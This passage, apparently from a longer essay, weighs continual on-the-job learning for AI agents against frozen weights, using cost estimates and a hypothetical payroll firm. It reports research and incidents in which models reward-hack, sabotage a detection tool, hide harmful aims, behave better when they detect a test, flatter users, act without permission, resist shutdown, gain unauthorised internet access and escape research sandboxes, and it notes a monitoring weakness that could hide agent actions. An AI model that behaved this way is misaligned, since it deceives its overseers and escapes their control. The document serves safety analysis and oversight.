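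Sharing even part of the weights can cause problems. Some systems save memory by splitting adapters into a component that all customers share and a small one for each customer. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) warns that this may weaken the separation between customers' data. With one such method, each new customer's data changes the shared component, which silently changes the model for everyone else. Cirrus Sleep could test its payroll agent in March and get different results in April because a hospital had signed up.

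If firms can't pool what they learn, each of the 10,000 pays $2,000 to teach the common part of the job, a total of $20 million. A laboratory can teach the same lessons for $2 million by inventing a company, because no real firm owns the emails. Firms' reluctance to share is therefore one of the better reasons to pay for simulated workplaces. This reason doesn't apply everywhere, as Cursor's retraining on its users' reactions shows, and it would matter less if firms could share general lessons without the underlying records.

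### When an environment costs a few cents

All of these sums are for simulations built by people. AI can already build simple ones for less than a dollar each. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that turns a one-sentence request, such as one for ten email tasks of medium difficulty, into working environments. One agent interprets the request, another writes the tasks and any software they need, and a third checks the result. The system produced 1,040 environments for $80, or about 8 cents each. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), a model rebuilt phone and web app tasks from records of agents using the real apps. It made 1,118 environments for $302.12, or 27 cents each, and 83% of them passed the system's own checks. In *Tev* (2026), coding agents write a generator once, and the generator produces each new environment without a model, in about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time.

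With environments this cheap, nearly all of F is the cost of computing for practice. For example, a model might make 64 attempts at each of 100 generated tasks, which cost 27 cents apiece. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, the length Erdil and colleagues give for a typical older coding task, the model produces and trains on 128 million tokens. At Tinker's prices, the total is about $160 for the 8-billion-parameter model and $1,830 for the 397-billion-parameter one, excluding the smaller charge for reading input.

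Learning the local part of the job cost $3,000 in the example. At $160, practice in a simulation built for a single workplace would save money if it replaced just over 5% of that learning. With the large model, it would have to replace about 61%. F can therefore be small enough to justify a simulation for one workplace (N = 1), at least for tasks as short as these.

At Cirrus Sleep, the agent might get somebody's final pay wrong after the payroll vendor redesigns the leave screen, and the clerk would correct it. That night, software would copy the new screen, invent 100 employees with different balances and approvals, and train the firm's adapter on them. In the morning, it would test the adapter on a few old cases before the agent went back to work. The agent would have practised in a training environment, but it would also have learned on the job in the narrow sense, because its own work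 after release would have changed its weights. Javed's proposal that an agent should build its own simulator and correct it from experience would have much the same result.

This would also remove much of Patel's objection in the macrophage case. The biologist would still have to say which dots are macrophages, because the software can't identify them. Labelling 500 dots at ten seconds each would take her less than an hour and a half and cost about $83, compared with the $600 for corrections.

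Cheap environments don't help when the missing information is a single fact, such as the promise to Tom. Until somebody mentions the promise, nothing would lead the software to make any of its invented invoices due on arrival, and once somebody does, a note is enough.

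## Is it safer to finish all learning before release?

An agent that retrained overnight on invented payroll cases would start each morning with weights nobody had used. Cirrus Sleep could test the agent on a few old cases, which would show whether it still calculates final pay correctly, but not whether it had become more willing to hide a mistake. A laboratory that finishes all training before release can spend weeks looking for such problems, because it tests the same weights its customers will use.

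### The case for frozen weights

Amodei made this argument to Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, in *Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?* (February 2026). Douthat asked how stable the values of millions of AI agents would be once they were interacting. Amodei answered that a lot could go wrong across so many situations, but that every agent has the same fixed weights, so "the alignment is a constant thing". (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.) He said that models that learned at work would bring new alignment problems, and he doubted that such models were necessary. He could imagine a world that keeps AI safe by doing without them, perhaps under an international treaty.

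Anthropic was nevertheless working on such models, as he told Patel that month. A company can research something without releasing it, but holding back gets harder if a competitor releases it first.

Testing is much cheaper when every customer has the same weights. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a laboratory needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 10 cents a trial, that costs $3,000, and the result applies to every copy. If 10,000 workplaces each had their own weights, the same check would take 300 million trials and cost $30 million, and each workplace would have to repeat its tests after every update.

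A fault that the laboratory misses also reaches every customer. If those 10,000 workplaces each give the model 100 tasks a day, the dangerous behaviour will happen about 100 times a day. But somebody will probably notice it fairly soon, and the laboratory can then withdraw that version everywhere.

Developers sometimes catch a model's faults before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes The Wall Street Journal. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. If a released model had developed the same faults while learning on the job, customers would have been the ones to discover them.

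Fixed weights also stop users from teaching a model bad habits. Microsoft said its chatbot Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, but withdrew it within a day of its launch in March 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages. Some users had just told Tay to repeat their words, so learning explains only part of what went wrong.

Another reason to finish learning before release is that developers protect a model differently at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet rely on a model's alignment during training, so it depends on isolation and monitoring. Once employees or customers use the model, it needs wider access, and its alignment matters more. A model whose weights changed on the job would have the uncertain alignment of a model in training and the access of a released one.

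### Change after approval

The law in Europe and the United States lets a product keep learning if its maker says beforehand what will change. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. These duties don't apply yet.

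The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar scheme for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, it can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, it might use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that reads scans, and release the update only if it passes a fixed accuracy test. The guidance also allows updates that differ between hospitals.

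Such a plan suits a device with one narrow purpose. It would be harder to write for an agent at Cirrus Sleep, because the maker can't list everything the agent will learn in a year at the office. The maker could list limits instead. The agent might be allowed to learn how the firm words its letters and where it keeps its records, but not to make payments without approval.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning that model on the clerk's 2,000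 emails would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly two million times less than the threshold.

A small amount of training can still change a model's behavior a great deal, so the amount of computing used is a crude measure of risk. The original developers have duties that depend on what changed in the model. OpenAI must revise its safety report on a model if further training changes what the model can do, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It has also promised to consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers some models that only its own staff use, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight.

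### Behaviour that changes while the weights don't

A frozen model's behaviour depends on its input as well as its weights, and saved notes are part of the input. Suppose the agent at Cirrus Sleep has written 30 notes, and its software can include or leave out each one. That makes 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets of notes for a single invoice. The laboratory can't have tested any of them, because the agent wrote the notes after release.

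AI alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that a model with lasting memory will accumulate new beliefs and habits, and that its alignment may shift as it does. His argument covers any learning that outlasts a session, whether through saved notes or updated weights. He has since become somewhat more hopeful about models that keep learning, but in a comment on the LessWrong essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* he still called himself "not-very-optimistic", partly because nobody knows how much of this learning would break present assumptions.

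Outsiders can corrupt the agent's notes too. Somebody might write to Cirrus Sleep in the haulier's name with a new bank account number, and if the agent saves it, Tom's next payment goes to a thief. The damage could be immediate because the model doesn't need to be trained on the note. But the clerk can find the note and delete it, which she couldn't do with a habit in the model's weights. The forged note also affects only one firm.

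Amodei's "constant" alignment is therefore a property of the weights. The whole agent would have constant alignment only if it forgot everything between sessions, and then it couldn't remember to pay Tom on arrival. The more an agent relies on its notes, the less we can learn from testing the frozen model about how the agent will behave after a year at work.

### What a faulty grader can teach

A model that stops learning before release also keeps any bad behavior it learned in training. Vendors check their graders for loopholes before selling them, but they miss some, and a model that exploits one may learn bad behavior that goes well beyond cheating on that task.

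MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by training it on documents that described them or by mentioning them in its instructions. Then they gave it reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its products, choosing ones where those tricks worked. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to cheating at code.

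The model did two things that nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers involved private reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly reply. When they gave it an ordinary job as a coding agent, helping to build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and the resulting tools were only about 65% as effective as they should have been.

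After Anthropic's usual safety training, which rewards good answers in ordinary conversation, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A laboratory that tested only conversation could release such a model to every customer.

Three countermeasures worked. The researchers could prevent the model from cheating, make the safety training more varied, or, most surprisingly, tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. With that instruction, the model still cheated in nearly every attempt, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think a model normally connects cheating with being a bad character, because people write about it that way, and that permission breaks the connection. They called the method inoculation prompting, and Anthropic said it had begun to use it. The method limits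 how far the damage spreads but doesn't stop the cheating itself, so a laboratory still needs good graders.

The experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often, because MacDiarmid and colleagues made cheating much more likely than in normal training and chose environments they knew to be vulnerable. But other researchers had found a similar effect in different conditions. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with whatever words the grader rewarded. The model then sometimes talked about wanting to rule over people and tried to avoid being shut down.

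These results don't show that learning on the job is safer. An adapter that trains overnight on Cirrus Sleep's corrections also needs a grader, and a small firm will check that grader less carefully than a laboratory would. If the adapter learned to cheat, the cheating would affect one firm instead of thousands, but probably nobody would be running tests that could reveal it.

### Good behaviour only in the test

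The advantage of testing the same weights that customers use also shrinks if a model can tell a test from real work. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked models how likely each was to be a test. The score was the chance that a random test got a higher rating than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

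Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to secretly withhold or distort information, and the rate at which it did so fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that suspicion, the model behaved better, and when they weakened it, the model behaved worse. So the real improvement was probably smaller than the measured one.

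These models are old, and newer ones may well be better at telling the difference. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, treat the problem as current. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and decide in advance what level of recognition would stop them from going ahead, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders also shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to conceal what it is doing.

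Simulated workplaces could make this worse. A model that has practised in thousands of them could learn to recognise them by details such as badly copied websites and employees with oddly tidy life stories. It might then learn to ask before paying a supplier in a simulation but be less careful in a real office. Or it might mistake a real office for a simulation and act as if nothing there matters. To find out, a laboratory would have to watch the model do real work, which it can do without changing any weights.

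### One model with everybody's skills

Training one model for as many jobs as possible spreads the cost of training most widely. But every copy can then do things that most of its users will never need. Cirrus Sleep's payroll agent doesn't need to know how to break into a computer network. If it does know, a fault in its alignment, or a criminal who gains control of it, could do far more harm than if the agent could only do payroll.

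OpenAI already sells a model with this combination. It has advertised GPT-6 Astra as able to organise a calendar, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that Astra might have reached "critical" ability in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's scheme. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can limit who may use certain abilities, but those abilities remain in the weights of every copy.

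An AI company could confine training in sensitive occupations to a separate adapter and load it only for customers who need it. This should work better for laboratory chemistry than for cybersecurity, which overlaps so much with programming that a good coding model will have many of the same skills anyway. If Amodei is right that varied practice produces general skill, models may also acquire dangerous abilities that nobody trained them in.

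Learning payroll at Cirrus Sleep wouldn't remove any of these abilities, because the agent would start from the same broadly trained weights. It would help only if laboratories trained their models in fewer fields, but then the agent would be less experienced and make more mistakes in the office.

### Harm before release

Things can still go wrong before release, even if a model finishes all its learning by then. In July 2026, during tests of their cybersecurity skills, several OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to the internet and to the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes most of this to a research model that only its own staff could use, running with reduced safeguards.

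OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, so that detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If a serious alert reaches the staff, they are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

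OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. If monitoring added 20% to the full $2,400 that Mechanize estimates for training on one task, the increase would be $480 per task, or $240,000 for the example company's 500 tasks. Monitoring is therefore making practice in simulations more expensive for models with dangerous abilities.

The new safeguards didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September a model in training got limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a close call with an out-of-control model"). Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. The company said none of the routes to the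 internet was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

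None of these incidents required a released model, and the one in July happened during testing rather than training. They are a strong objection to the idea that danger begins at release, but they don't show that learning at work would be safer. OpenAI can cut a research cluster off from the internet completely, as it now does when it trains its leading models, but an agent learning its job at Cirrus Sleep would need the firm's email.

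That restriction also makes simulations more necessary, because a model that can't reach real websites during training has to practise on copies, even if those copies quickly go out of date.

### Safety cases for training

Developers' own rules used to focus on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "high" ability in a dangerous field. If the model's ability is "critical", it requires them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

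In September OpenAI went further and proposed safety cases for training itself. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal, because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

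The documentation would cover alignment, isolation and monitoring. 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety rules for AI training") how the company would review it. Someone outside the group that wrote the documentation writes a "dissent report" on its weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then read both, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't answer an urgent alert in time, training stops automatically.

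The part most relevant to simulated workplaces concerns the environments. OpenAI wants developers to have agents look for faulty ones and repair them, to check training data by hand and to make graders penalise attempts to exploit them. A vendor's buggy payroll simulation would then be a safety problem as well as a poor product. But the people who write, criticise and approve the case all work for the company that wants to train the model, and those with a veto may be unwilling to use it.

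Both companies went further in November. According to IT之家, OpenAI described a control system on the 18th that can stop its research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It also now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. On the 30th, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November until at least January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that the purpose was a higher standard of safety and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

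Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains each model that "advances the frontier" before using the model in research on more capable ones. The wait treats first use inside the company as a step that needs its own precautions. These measures are voluntary, and their effect on safety is still unknown. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay achieves less than it once would have.

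### How often to update

Between never changing a model's weights and changing them all the time, a laboratory can collect lessons from use, train on them in batches and test each batch before release. The three choices keep different safeguards:

| Safeguard | No updates | Tested batches | Continuous updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use the weights that the laboratory tested | Always | Always | Only until the next update |
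| One test covers every copy | Yes | Yes, if everyone gets the same batch | Only if all copies share each update |
| The laboratory can return to an earlier version | Only to an older model | Yes | Yes, if it saves copies often |
| Users can't change the weights | Yes | They influence them through data that the laboratory can check | They change them before anyone checks |
| The weights can take in a correction | Never | In the next batch | Within hours |

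The last row also matters for safety, because a laboratory can't train a dangerous fault out of a frozen model. It can still block some requests, add instructions or withdraw the model.

Batches keep most of the advantages of frozen weights, but only if developers test for the right problems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too quick to flatter users and agree with them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the training had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests and a small trial with users. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Users had influenced the weights without anyone intending harm,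 but OpenAI could still restore the previous version for everyone.

Batching lessons also delays corrections. If a laboratory collects lessons for a month and tests the result for two weeks, a correction takes about 29 days on average to reach customers. Saved notes can supply most facts in the meantime, so the delay matters mainly for skills.

A firm can update a model continuously and still keep some safeguards. Herd suggests putting what a model learns into a removable adapter, though he isn't sure how well it would work. The firm could then keep old versions of the adapter. At 0.21 gigabytes each for an 8-billion-parameter model, nightly copies from 250 working days would take up about 53 gigabytes. Suppose Cirrus Sleep discovered in December that its agent had started to conceal mistakes, and the habit had persisted since it first appeared. The firm could test the middle copy, then the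 middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on, finding the night it began in about eight tests. Going back to before that night would also undo everything useful the agent had learned since, though the firm could teach it again if it had kept the records.

That search works only once somebody suspects a problem and has a test for it. A central laboratory can pay specialists to look for problems that customers haven't noticed, while a firm with 50 employees would depend on the clerk to find them. Her agent could reasonably update every night if it learned only how to word emails that she reads before they go out. If it could also pay suppliers without asking her, new weights should have to pass a proper test before the agent used them to make payments.
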